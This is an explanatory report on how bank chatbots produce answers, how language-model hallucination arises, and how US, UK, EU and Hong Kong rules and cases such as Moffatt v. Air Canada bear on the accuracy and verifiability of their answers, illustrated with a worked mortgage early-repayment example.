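# Verifiable answers from bank chatbots: what regulators expect and how language model hallucination bears on it

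## How bank chatbots produce answers and what counts as hallucination

A bank chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions in conversation, by text or voice, usually in the bank's app or on its website. Banks adopted chatbots largely to spend less on call centres, and for years most chatbots could only match keywords to fixed replies. Some now use a large language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text that writes a new reply to each question. The model can answer questions the bank didn't foresee, but it sometimes gives false answers that read as fluently as its true ones. This is usually called hallucination. Financial regulators have mostly responded by applying banks' existing duties on accurate information, record-keeping, oversight and testing. Few have a rule that explicitly requires a chatbot's answers to be verifiable, meaning that they can be checked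 against a document or record.

A customer of an imaginary bank owes £200,000 on a fixed-rate mortgage and asks the bank's chatbot what it would cost to repay the whole loan now. Lenders often charge for repaying a fixed-rate loan early. Under this bank's published tariff, the customer can repay 10% of the balance free and pays 2% on the rest. That makes £20,000 free and leaves £180,000 subject to the 2% charge, so the answer is £3,600.

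### Three designs

Any of three kinds of program may be answering the customer's question, and the chat window can look much the same for each.

The oldest type is the rule-based bot. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains that these bots use a decision tree or keywords to select preset replies. The mortgage customer taps "Mortgages", then "Repay early", and reads a paragraph written by bank staff, perhaps with a link to the tariff. The bot can't calculate a figure unless someone has programmed a calculator into it. The CFPB compared these bots to a command line, because customers must find the right phrase to get an answer. Still, every sentence the bot can display was written in advance, so the bank had the chance to read it.

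In the second design, a model reads the question but does not write the answer. It sorts the message by what the customer seems to want and returns the best match from the bank's library of stored answers. "Can I clear my home loan early?" and "what's the penalty if I pay it all off" have almost no words in common, yet both should lead to the same entry. The main weakness is that the model may return the wrong entry, such as one on settling a personal loan, or one too general to help. One person complained to the CFPB about a chatbot that kept repeating unhelpful answers from the FAQ page. This design looks like that to customers when it fails, though a keyword bot could behave the same way.

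The third design is the generative chatbot, in which the language model writes the reply itself. It can take the customer's balance, apply the tariff and explain the calculation in a new sentence. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, let ten of them test such systems in a sandbox, a controlled test environment. HKMA's report on the trials, *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), describes the technology's core capability as the power "to create, rather than merely retrieve". This capability also creates the risk, because the customer may receive a sentence that nobody at the bank has seen.

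Banks also combine the designs. One bank in the Hong Kong trials found that product and service names in its training data seemed to cause errors in the model's answers. It had the model write a placeholder instead, which the bank could fill with the name or value from a live database. In the mortgage case, the model would write the sentence with a gap for the amount, and the bank's system would supply the £3,600.

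### How many banks use generative chatbots

Regulators' main surveys do not separately count banks that let a generative chatbot write to customers, so the available figures need careful interpretation.

The nearest recent survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have run on the subject, published in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the findings, 16% of respondents used AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks as well as produce text) for automated customer communications, rising to 34% with planned deployments included. Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions on agents, and they included insurers and investment firms as well as banks. Across the wider survey of 196 firms, 86% used AI of some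 kind, so customer communication is evidently one of the later uses that firms adopt.

*Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, reports a much higher share, with 55% of surveyed banks using general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes. But the EBA counted fraud alerts and tools that help call-centre staff along with automated question-and-answer services and digital assistants. The 55% is better read as an upper limit on the share of those banks with generative chatbots than as an estimate of it.

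The shift is recent in Hong Kong. The HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data* (2024), which covered 28 retail institutions in May 2024, found that customer chatbots were already a common use of AI in general, with 12 reported cases. It also found that 39% of the institutions were using or planning to use generative AI, mostly for internal work such as summarising and translating. The uses closest to customers were drafting replies and sales material. The HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (2025) reported that 75% of surveyed banks had brought AI into their operations, up from 59% in 2022, but did not give separate figures for chatbots. HSBC (2025) described sandbox experiments meant to improve its chatbot, and reported that 49% of the customers it surveyed were sceptical about the accuracy of AI services.

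The largest and oldest figures come from the US, where the CFPB reported that the ten biggest commercial banks all had chatbots and that about 37% of the population used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Much of the industry then used simple rule-based bots, so these figures show how many people a bank chatbot can reach but provide very little information about generative ones.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed 352 financial firms and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. In its *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 70% of each group named hallucination and unreliable output among the top risks of AI, second only to data privacy. Participation was voluntary, and firms already engaged with AI were probably more likely to reply.

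### How a language model writes

A language model handles text in small units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a reply it goes through the same steps over and over:

1. It takes in all the text so far: the bank's instructions, the customer's question, any documents the bank has supplied, and whatever part of the reply already exists.
2. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place.
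3. It turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to the first step, until the token it picks is one that marks the end of the reply.

The model gets its scores from training, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next in the training text receive high probability. Later rounds of training shape the model's manner and usefulness (and can reward guessing over admitting ignorance), but the model still writes the same way, and no step in that process checks the finished sentence against the bank's tariff. Good grammar and a confident tone appear in nearly all the training text, so the model reproduces them almost always. A particular bank's early repayment charge may appear in that text once, in an old version, or not at all. The CFPB made the same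 point about the chatbots of the time, writing that the statistics behind them were poorly suited to telling true information from false. Newer models make fewer mistakes but still write token by token.

Banks can adjust how the software picks. The main setting is temperature, written T. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. A low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature of zero means in practice that the software always takes the likeliest. Two further settings shorten the list of candidates. Top-k keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to p. To answer customers' product questions, one bank in the Hong Kong sandbox chose a temperature of around 0.1 to 0.3, a top-p of 0.4 to 0.6 and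 a top-k of 10 to 30.

The HKMA report presents such settings as a way to make a model favour "high-probability, factual outputs". But a high-probability output can be false, as some invented numbers for the mortgage question show. Suppose the model learned mostly from last year's tariff, under which the charge was £1,800, and has written "The early repayment charge is" and must now produce a figure. At a temperature of 1, it gives £1,800 a probability of 50%, the correct £3,600 a probability of 30%, and £4,000 the remaining 20%. (Real models would split each figure into several tokens.) At a temperature of 0.2, the probabilities become about 92%, 7% and 1%. A top-p of 0.5 would leave £1,800 as the only candidate. Cautious settings reduce the errors that occur when the correct answer is the most probable but a wrong one is drawn, but they make an error that the model has learned, like this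 one, more consistent.

### What counts as hallucination

Hallucination is output that reads as plausible but is false, unsupported or misleadingly incomplete. Official definitions vary in scope. The HKMA's 2025 sandbox report limits the term to information that is "factually incorrect or entirely fabricated". Its 2024 circular to banks, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is broader, covering realistic-seeming outputs that are "factually incorrect, incomplete, lack important information, or lack relevance to the context".

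The mortgage question can go wrong in four ways that matter for checking.

| Answer the customer gets | Fault | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing" | Invented | No tariff, old or new |
| £1,800 | Outdated | Last year's tariff: 1% of £180,000 |
| £4,000 | Incomplete | The current 2% rate on the full £200,000, with the free allowance left out |
| £3,600, drawn from no document | True but unsupported | Text the model absorbed in training, or chance |

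The wrong answers cause different kinds of harm. A customer told "nothing" is £3,600 short on the day of repayment, and one told £1,800 is short by half that. The £4,000 answer is only £400 too high, but it could put someone off a repayment that would have saved them money.

An outdated answer is hard to catch because a genuine document once supported it. The HKMA traces some of these answers to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the bank's own material. The fine-tuned model relies on a "static snapshot of knowledge" that becomes outdated. A bank that supplies the tariff with each question avoids this problem only if somebody replaces the file when the tariff changes.

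The HKMA's 2024 and 2025 definitions differ on incomplete answers. Either would cover the £4,000 answer, because the number is wrong. But suppose the chatbot had replied, "The charge for early repayment is 2%." That is the current rate, and a reader could confirm it in the tariff, but it would still lead the customer to work out £4,000. The 2024 definition plainly covers this kind of answer and the 2025 definition arguably does not, so the broader 2024 definition is more useful for customer service. It also covers irrelevant replies, such as a correct explanation of how to overpay by £100 a month, although customers can usually see for themselves that a reply has missed their question.

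Neither wording covers the bare answer of £3,600. The answer is correct, and a customer who relies on it comes to no harm. It belongs on the list because the same process could as easily have produced £1,800, and no one could tell which reply to trust without checking the tariff. A bank that tested its chatbot only by marking answers right or wrong would miss this problem.

### Regulators and the force of what they publish

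More than one authority may take an interest in such an answer. A conduct regulator oversees how firms treat customers, and would want to know whether the reply misled this one. The FCA does this in Britain, and the CFPB has much of the role for consumer finance in the United States. A prudential regulator checks that the bank is sound and well run, which includes keeping systems such as chatbots under control. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, does this work in Britain, and the Federal Reserve shares it with other agencies in the United States. Securities regulators oversee investment business, and would be involved if the customer asked the chatbot which shares to sell to pay off the mortgage.

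Countries divide these responsibilities differently. The Monetary Authority of Singapore covers all three fields. In India, the Reserve Bank of India oversees banks and the Securities and Exchange Board of India oversees securities markets. In the EU, national authorities and the European Central Bank supervise banks day to day, while the EBA mainly writes common standards and guidelines. The HKMA supervises both the soundness and the conduct of Hong Kong's banks, but firms outside banking can fall outside its guidance. The South China Morning Post's report on the 2024 circular mentioned Tiger Brokers, a firm beyond the HKMA's remit that already had a chatbot offering stock advice.

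These bodies' publications also differ in legal force. A statute is law made by a legislature. A regulator makes rules under powers granted by statute, and a firm that breaks a rule can face a penalty. Supervisory guidance explains how the regulator expects firms to meet their duties. Departing from it is not normally an offence in itself, but a bank should be ready to explain to its supervisor why it did so. A research report presents findings and is not binding.

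One document can mix these levels. In its 2024 circular, the HKMA "expects" banks to apply its principles to generative AI, which is the language of guidance. It also tells them to comply with the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, a statute that binds them with or without the circular. The 2025 sandbox report carries less weight than either. The covering letter, HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), introduced it as a summary of "practical insights", so a bank that sets its temperature at 0.5 has not breached anything. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from supervisory work, is harder to classify. Its examples are not rules, but a firm whose practice matches the poor ones has been warned. The CFPB's report on chatbots is research, and its statement that chatbots must comply with all applicable federal consumer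 financial laws creates no new duty, because the duty and any penalty for a wrong answer come from those laws.

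## The duty to give customers accurate answers

A bank is responsible for a false answer about its charges in much the same way whether a clerk, a web page or a chatbot gives it. Most of the laws that make it responsible are older than generative chatbots and apply to any means of communication. They differ on what makes an answer unlawful and whether having taken care is a defence.

### The US ban on deceptive acts

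The Dodd-Frank Act, a US statute of 2010, prohibits providers of consumer financial products from engaging in unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices. CFPB examiners apply the ban using a manual chapter dated March 2022, *Unfair, Deceptive, or Abusive Acts or Practices*. The chapter is guidance and, unlike the statute, is not binding.

Deception is the part of the ban that best fits a wrong answer. According to the manual, a statement or omission is deceptive when it meets three conditions:

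1. It misleads the consumer or is likely to do so.
2. The consumer's interpretation of it is reasonable in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product.

A misleading answer about a charge can easily meet these conditions. Examiners look at the overall impression, so a true sentence can deceive if it leaves out something the customer needed. An answer can be misleading even if only a significant minority of customers would reasonably take the false meaning. The CFPB presumes that cost information and any express claim about a financial product are material. The bank does not have to have intended to deceive anyone.

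Unfairness is a separate test. An act is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury, so a chatbot that repeats one error to thousands of customers could meet that part of the test. Abusive conduct includes taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who doesn't understand a product's costs, and an honest mistake would rarely amount to that.

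The CFPB may revise its reading of the ban. Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026), a law firm's article from January, reported that the bureau was considering a rule on what counts as abusive. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026), the bureau expected to take a preliminary step on the whole ban in November 2026. But ABA Banking Journal (2026) noted that the agenda was current only to 13 January, so the date may have slipped. A new definition of "abusive" would not change the test for deception. The Federal Reserve uses the same three conditions when it examines banks for deceptive practices, so the test does not depend on the CFPB alone.

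### The CFPB's chatbot report

In its June 2023 report on chatbots, the CFPB criticized them mainly for giving customers wrong answers and leaving customers without help. It relied on complaints sent to the bureau, companies' announcements and outside studies.

There is fairly direct evidence that customers go without help. One customer with a credit card payment due that day complained that the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles" and expected a late fee. The CFPB called such experiences "doom loops". It also cited a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% still needed help from a person, although the figures came from a Forbes article about holiday customer service, not a study of banks.

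The evidence about wrong answers is weaker. The studies the CFPB cited tested general-purpose systems from early 2023 and before, such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not bank chatbots. The complaint closest to describing a chatbot error came from a customer who was told in a chat that the bank would open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours. No credit arrived, and another agent later confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute. The customer wrote of "chat agents", so the false promise may well have come from people. The report makes a good case that a chatbot's wrong answer could break the law, but it gives little idea of how often bank chatbots answer wrongly.

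The CFPB wrote that a bank may break a legal duty when its chatbot gets wrong information that the law requires to be accurate. A bank also runs a legal risk if the software fails to notice that a customer is invoking a federal right, for example by disputing a payment. A companion CFPB blog post said the bureau had repeatedly found that giving inaccurate information can be an unfair, deceptive or abusive act, including when customer service staff gave it in reply to a question. This is the nearest precedent for a chatbot because it shows that the ban on such acts covers answers to individual customers as well as advertisements. In its press release, the CFPB added that banks should not make a chatbot their main customer service channel when it is reasonably clear that the chatbot can't meet customers' needs.

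The CFPB said in a footnote that it did not intend the report to impose obligations or interpret any statute or regulation. The bureau has since labelled the blog post and press release as archived content that may be outdated, but the report itself had no such label in July 2026. Archiving them does not change the statute, though it may mean that the bureau's current leadership is less interested in the subject. Outsiders will also find it harder to repeat the research, because the bureau has announced that it will stop publishing the text of complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

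### The UK Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty is a set of FCA rules on how firms treat retail customers, in force since July 2023. The FCA's Handbook marks each paragraph as either a rule or guidance. The FCA edited the Duty's chapter in June 2026 through its *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026*, but changed little in the relevant parts beyond the wording of cross-references.

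The FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, which deals with customer understanding, contains the main rules on the content of an answer. A firm's communications must be "clear, fair and not misleading", meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make properly informed decisions in good time. These rules apply to every channel and include messages unrelated to a sale.

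Another rule covers one-to-one contact, which the FCA illustrates with a branch visit, a telephone call "or other interactive dialogue". A chatbot conversation appears to fit that description, although the rule does not name chatbots. If so, the bank must, where appropriate, tailor the answer to the individual customer and ask whether the customer has understood it, especially when the information prompts a decision, as the cost of repaying a mortgage does. Firms must also test communications before use where appropriate, monitor their effects and correct any problems they find. In March 2026 the FCA published findings on how well firms do this. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to consumer understanding outcome* (2026), the FCA's expectations apply to firms of every size, in proportion to their resources.

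The FCA's customer support rule, *PRIN 2A.6 Consumer Duty*, requires banks to ensure that customers don't face unreasonable barriers when they make a general enquiry, switch product, complain or end a contract. The rule applies even if a bank outsources its customer service, so the bank can't pass the responsibility to its chatbot supplier. A chatbot that keeps sending a customer back to the same options could break the rule even if all its answers were accurate.

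The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty* requires firms and supervisors to interpret all these duties according to what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm in the same business. A firm must also avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. If it finds that its acts or omissions have caused such harm, it must put matters right, with compensation where appropriate.

The FCA enforces the Duty but chose not to give customers a right to sue over breaches. A customer can instead complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles individual disputes. Its final decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The service has received complaints about chatbots. Its decision *DRN-5841033* concerns a man who could not get his full credit card number from Santander's chatbot. In *DRN-5892353*, about an incentive for switching accounts, the ombudsman accepted that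 HSBC had first given the customer incorrect information but noted that the bank had quickly corrected it. These decisions do not set rules for other banks. In *DRN-5671811*, a complaint against Barclays, an ombudsman explained that the service does not regulate businesses or punish them for errors.

### Accuracy of the customer's own data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any personal data in a chatbot's answers to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Customers have a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and a breach of the accuracy requirement can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. UK law has a nearly identical version of the regulation.

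Personal data means information relating to an identifiable person. The mortgage customer's £200,000 balance is personal data, and a charge calculated from it most likely is too, but the bank's general rate of 2% is not. If the chatbot gave two customers the same wrong rate but used it to calculate a charge for only one of them, the principle would help only that customer. EU consumer law fills much of this gap because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements about price, whether or not they relate to a particular person.

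It is also unclear what the bank should correct. Its ledger may be right and only the chatbot's sentence wrong. Deleting that sentence from the chat history could destroy the customer's proof of what the chatbot wrote. A sensible remedy would be to send the customer the right figure and mark the old one as an error.

A joint taskforce of European data protection authorities examined ChatGPT and reported in May 2024 that users are likely to take its output as accurate, and that the accuracy principle applies in any case. This gives little support to a bank that might argue that nobody should treat a language model's output as fact because the model only produces likely text. The report is not binding, but it reflects the views of the authorities that enforce the regulation.

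### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case about an airline. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada, issued the ruling.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page that stated this policy correctly.

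To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five. It held that a company serving consumers must take reasonable care that what it tells them is accurate and not misleading.

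Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it did not produce them. The tribunal awarded a total of C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

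The decision binds only Moffatt and Air Canada, and other courts don't have to follow it, even in British Columbia. The National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that small claims courts probably wouldn't set the rules on AI and corporate liability. It is also unclear whether the case involved hallucination. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* noted that it might not have used AI at all. The wrong reply could have been an outdated sentence written by an employee.

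Even so, the reasoning would easily apply to a bank. Sookman (2024) described the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier cases on companies' pre-programmed tools. Like an airline's customer, a bank's customer is asking a company about its own prices and has good reason to think the company knows them.

### Later decisions

A Chinese court reached the opposite result on quite different facts. In June 2025 a man named Liang used a general-purpose AI application to look up a university. Sixth Tone reported that the application described a campus that did not exist and kept repeating that it was real. When Liang presented evidence, the application generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not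 Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*.

The court dismissed the claim. The CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* explains that the court treated the output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to show that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused damage. Song and Wang, who date the ruling to December 2025, report that the developer had met its duty of care by using technical measures common in the industry and warning users that content might be inaccurate. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates the ruling to January 2026 and adds that it became final because neither side appealed. The ruling binds the two parties, but other Chinese courts need not follow it.

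In both cases the judges refused to treat the software as a legal person. This hurt Air Canada, which could not blame its chatbot, but helped the Chinese developer, whose chatbot could not make a binding promise. The main difference between the cases is that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about the airline's own fares, whereas the Chinese developer ran a general tool that made a false statement about somebody else's campus. A bank that answers questions about its own mortgages is much closer to the airline.

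The same distinction limits how far a US ruling in favour of a developer applies to banks. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. A customer who asks a bank about its charges has far less reason to doubt the answer.

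### The mortgage answers under each duty

Suppose that the customer with the £200,000 mortgage could rely on each of these laws in turn. The correct charge is £3,600.

| Answer | US deception ban | UK Consumer Duty | Data protection accuracy | Negligence, as in *Moffatt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing" (invented) | Probable breach | Probable breach | Inaccurate | Liable if the bank was careless and the customer lost money |
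| £1,800 (outdated) | Probable breach | Probable breach | Inaccurate and out of date | The same |
| £4,000 (incomplete) | Probable breach | Probable breach | Inaccurate | The same, but loss is harder to prove |
| £3,600, from no document (true but unsupported) | Probably none | None from the answer alone | Accurate | No claim |

The outdated answer is treated like any other wrong answer, even though a real tariff once supported it. If anything, the bank is in a worse position than if the chatbot had invented the figure, because the bank knew the tariff had changed and could have replaced the file.

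The incomplete answer is harder to judge when it contains no false number, as in "The charge for early repayment is 2%." This sentence is true, but it could be deceptive under US law because it omits the allowance, and a reasonable customer would apply the 2% to the whole loan. It would probably also fail the Consumer Duty, which requires an answer that meets the customer's information needs. Data protection law would not apply, since the sentence contains nothing about the customer.

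Only a negligence claim depends on loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied, and it awarded the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare. The mortgage customer had no comparable lower price, because the true charge was always £3,600. A customer who was told the charge was nothing and then had to pay £3,600 has lost money only if the truth would have led to a different decision, such as waiting until the fixed rate ended or repaying only the free 10%. If the £4,000 answer put a customer off repaying, the loss would be the extra interest paid, and that customer may never learn of the mistake.

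The unsupported answer of £3,600 is largely outside all four laws, because they mainly cover whether the customer received the truth. US advertising law is a partial exception. It requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so an advertiser can break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. Extending that doctrine to a chatbot's reply would be new. The Consumer Duty is also a partial exception, because a bank that relied on answers that were right only by luck might be failing in its separate duties to test and monitor its communications.

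### Whether a warning protects the bank

Many chatbots display a warning such as "This answer may be inaccurate." Hong Kong's guidance requires banks to warn users about the limits of generative AI, so such a warning can help a bank comply. It is much less certain that the warning protects the bank when an answer is wrong.

There is a reasonable case that a warning should count in the bank's favour. The US test for deception depends on how a reasonable consumer would interpret a statement, and a clear warning changes the interpretation. A warning also helps a bank argue that the customer could have avoided any harm, since looking up a charge in a published tariff takes a few minutes. The courts in Hangzhou and Georgia both counted warnings in the developer's favour. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a careless reference about a client's finances but escaped liability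 because it had given the reference "without responsibility". However, that dispute was between businesses, and later statutes restrict such disclaimers, especially against consumers.

Some people in the industry have gone further and argued that users should check the answers themselves. The CFPB's report quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that users understand they "need to be responsible for verifying what the models say". He also worried that people would check less as the models improved, which is a good reason not to rely on users to check.

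The case against general warnings is stronger where a bank is answering questions about its own products. According to the CFPB's manual for examiners, fine print or a later truthful disclosure may not cure a misleading statement. One of its examples is a set of car-leasing advertisements that promised "$0 down" but disclosed costs of at least $1,000 in small, hard-to-read text. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged deception even though customers saw the full costs before they signed, and the companies settled. That small print at least contained the true costs, whereas the mortgage customer who reads "This answer may be inaccurate" still doesn't know which answers are wrong or what the right figure is.

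In Britain, FCA guidance tells firms to avoid unnecessary disclaimers. A warning on every reply, right or wrong, does little to help customers decide, and they soon stop noticing it. On data protection, the European taskforce concluded that warning users about unreliable output is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. *Moffatt* is only indirect authority on warnings, because the tribunal did not mention one. But it held that a customer need not double-check a company's answer on the company's own website, even when the answer links to the right page, and a company that gives a general warning is asking customers to do that checking.

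A specific warning is more likely to work than a general one. Under the manual, a disclosure should be prominent, easy to understand, placed where people will look, and close to the claim it qualifies. A warning such as "This is an estimate. Ask us for a repayment statement before you pay" could pass all four tests if it appeared directly under the figure. It would also give the customer a practical way to avoid the loss. It would still be a poor defence for a bank that knew its estimates were often wrong.

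### Whether reasonable care excuses a false answer

A bank might test its chatbot thoroughly, keep its tariff up to date, and still wrongly tell one customer in ten thousand that repayment is free. Whether the bank can defend itself by showing that it took care depends on which law applies.

Under US deception law, it mostly does not matter how hard the bank tried to be accurate, because the three conditions concern only the statement and its likely effect on the customer. Care could still influence whether an agency acts and what penalty it seeks. In negligence, by contrast, a company that took reasonable care is not liable, which is why the Chinese developer won. Air Canada might have defended itself in the same way, but the decision records no evidence from the airline about how it had built or checked its chatbot, so *Moffatt* gives little guidance on how much care would have been enough.

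The other two laws fall in between. Data protection law has a general accuracy requirement but requires only "every reasonable step" to correct errors. The Consumer Duty's ban on misleading communications has no express exception for careful firms, but the prudent-firm standard applies to it, and under FCA guidance firms do not have to prevent all harm. A single unforeseeable error by a well-run chatbot is probably not a breach. Under the same guidance, adopting one reasonable solution is not enough to count as acting prudently. A bank should also consider which customers that solution fails and what else it could do for them.

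Those who favour excusing careful banks point out that staff make mistakes too. They also argue that if the law required perfect accuracy, banks might withdraw chatbots that are, on the whole, more accurate and more available than the call centres they replace. This is a fair point about penalties, since punishing a bank for an error it could not have prevented achieves little.

It is less persuasive about who should bear the loss. The bank chose the technology, saves money by using it, and can see how often it fails, while the customer sees only one confident answer. For a simple question about charges, the bank could also have avoided the risk by using a calculator or a reply that staff had written in advance. Banks also had reason to expect hallucination, since most firms in the Cambridge survey counted it among the top risks of AI. So although a bank could argue that it did not foresee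 a particular wrong answer, it could not argue that it did not expect any.

On the fairest reading of the UK rules, good testing and quick correction of errors may protect a bank from a finding that it broke the Duty, but a customer who lost £3,600 because of the bank's mistake can still ask the ombudsman for compensation. The ombudsman will decide what is fair and reasonable in that case.

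## What it means for an answer to be verifiable

An answer is verifiable if a named party can check it against a source document or record at a stated time. To settle a complaint about a wrong charge, someone has to establish what the chatbot wrote and what the right charge was, which is possible only if the answer is verifiable. An answer can be easy for one person to check and impossible for another, so a bank that calls its chatbot's answers verifiable tells its customers very little unless it also says who can check them, against what, and when.

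The correct answer to the mortgage question is £3,600. To check it, a person needs the tariff, which gives the allowance and the rate, and the account record, which gives the balance. The customer can probably see both, but a stranger with only the tariff could confirm the rate and not the amount. The tariff also has to be the document that applies to the customer. If the customer's own mortgage contract fixed a different charge, the answer could match the published tariff and still be wrong. The tariff has to be the current version too, because checking against last year's would wrongly confirm £1,800.

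### Four ways to check an answer

| Who checks | When | Against what | What happens if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | On reading it | The tariff and the customer's own balance | The customer can query it before paying |
| The bank | Before sending it | The current tariff and the bank's ledger | The customer never sees it |
| The bank | Days or months afterwards | A stored copy of the answer, and the tariff in force that day | The bank can correct it, perhaps too late |
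| A supervisor or ombudsman | In a dispute, perhaps years later | Whatever the bank and the customer have kept | The bank may have to pay compensation |

Checking by the customer costs the bank least and is the least reliable of the four. The customer has to suspect an error, find the right passage and understand it. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct policy, and Moffatt still relied on the wrong reply. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, provides some evidence on how many people would think to check, from a survey of 5,026 UK adults. Only 23% of those who used AI trusted it to avoid misleading information, which suggests that most users would be at least a little wary. But 26% of consumers fell into two groups that trusted AI to avoid misleading them, to admit when it didn't know something, or both, and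 so had the least reason to check an answer against the tariff. The questions were about AI in general, and customers may well trust their own bank's chatbot more.

Customers may eventually have software that checks a chatbot's answers for them. Mills expects people to use AI agents to compare products and query their terms, and such an agent could read a tariff in a second or two. But the agent could also misread the tariff. The customer would then have two generated answers, one from the chatbot and one from the agent, and would still need the tariff to choose between them.

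Checking an answer before sending it protects the customer best, because a wrong answer never arrives, but it is also the hardest to do because customers expect a reply within seconds. Checking afterwards is slower but can find many errors at once. If a reviewer discovers that the chatbot quoted £1,800 from an old tariff, the bank can search its stored conversations for everyone who received that answer since the tariff changed, which no single customer could do. A supervisor or ombudsman depends almost entirely on records kept by others, and may have nothing to examine except the customer's screenshot.

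These checks cannot replace one another. The customer needs to see the relevant passage and the ombudsman needs a copy of the chatbot's replies, so a bank that provides only one of these leaves either the customer or the ombudsman with a poor check.

### Accuracy, explainability and traceability

An accurate answer is true, current and complete enough not to mislead. It isn't necessarily verifiable, and a verifiable answer may be wrong. If the chatbot writes £4,000 but shows the current tariff beside it, a careful reader will notice the free allowance and correct the figure. A customer who is given the right figure, £3,600, without a source can't confirm it unless they know where the bank publishes its charges.

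The definition is useful only if the named party has the document, or can get it without unreasonable effort, and can tell which document and version apply. If it were enough that the tariff is public and anyone can look it up, nearly every statement about a bank's charges would be verifiable, including the ones nobody will ever check. The bank's own staff would usually meet the stricter condition for the bare £3,600, but many customers would not.

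Explainability concerns why the model produced the text. An engineer might establish that a chatbot answered £1,800 because its training material contained last year's tariff, which would explain the answer well even though the answer is wrong. A customer can check an answer of £3,600 with a calculator, without knowing how language models work. Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't help much to verify an answer, because the model writes the explanation by the same process as the answer, and the explanation may be just as false.

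For a factual question, checking the answer is usually easier than explaining how the model produced it. But when a bank uses a model to decide something, such as whether to refuse a loan, no published document contains the right decision, so the applicant and the supervisor need to know the reasons. Much of what regulators have written about explainability is mainly about models that make such decisions, and it applies less well to a chatbot that quotes charges.

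Traceability concerns which inputs the system used. A log might show that the model received the current tariff and the correct balance before it wrote its reply. This rules out an outdated file as the cause of an error, but it doesn't show that the reply follows from the inputs. The model could have received both and still calculated a 2% charge on the full £200,000. A trace helps a reviewer find the right document, but the reviewer still has to check the reply against it.

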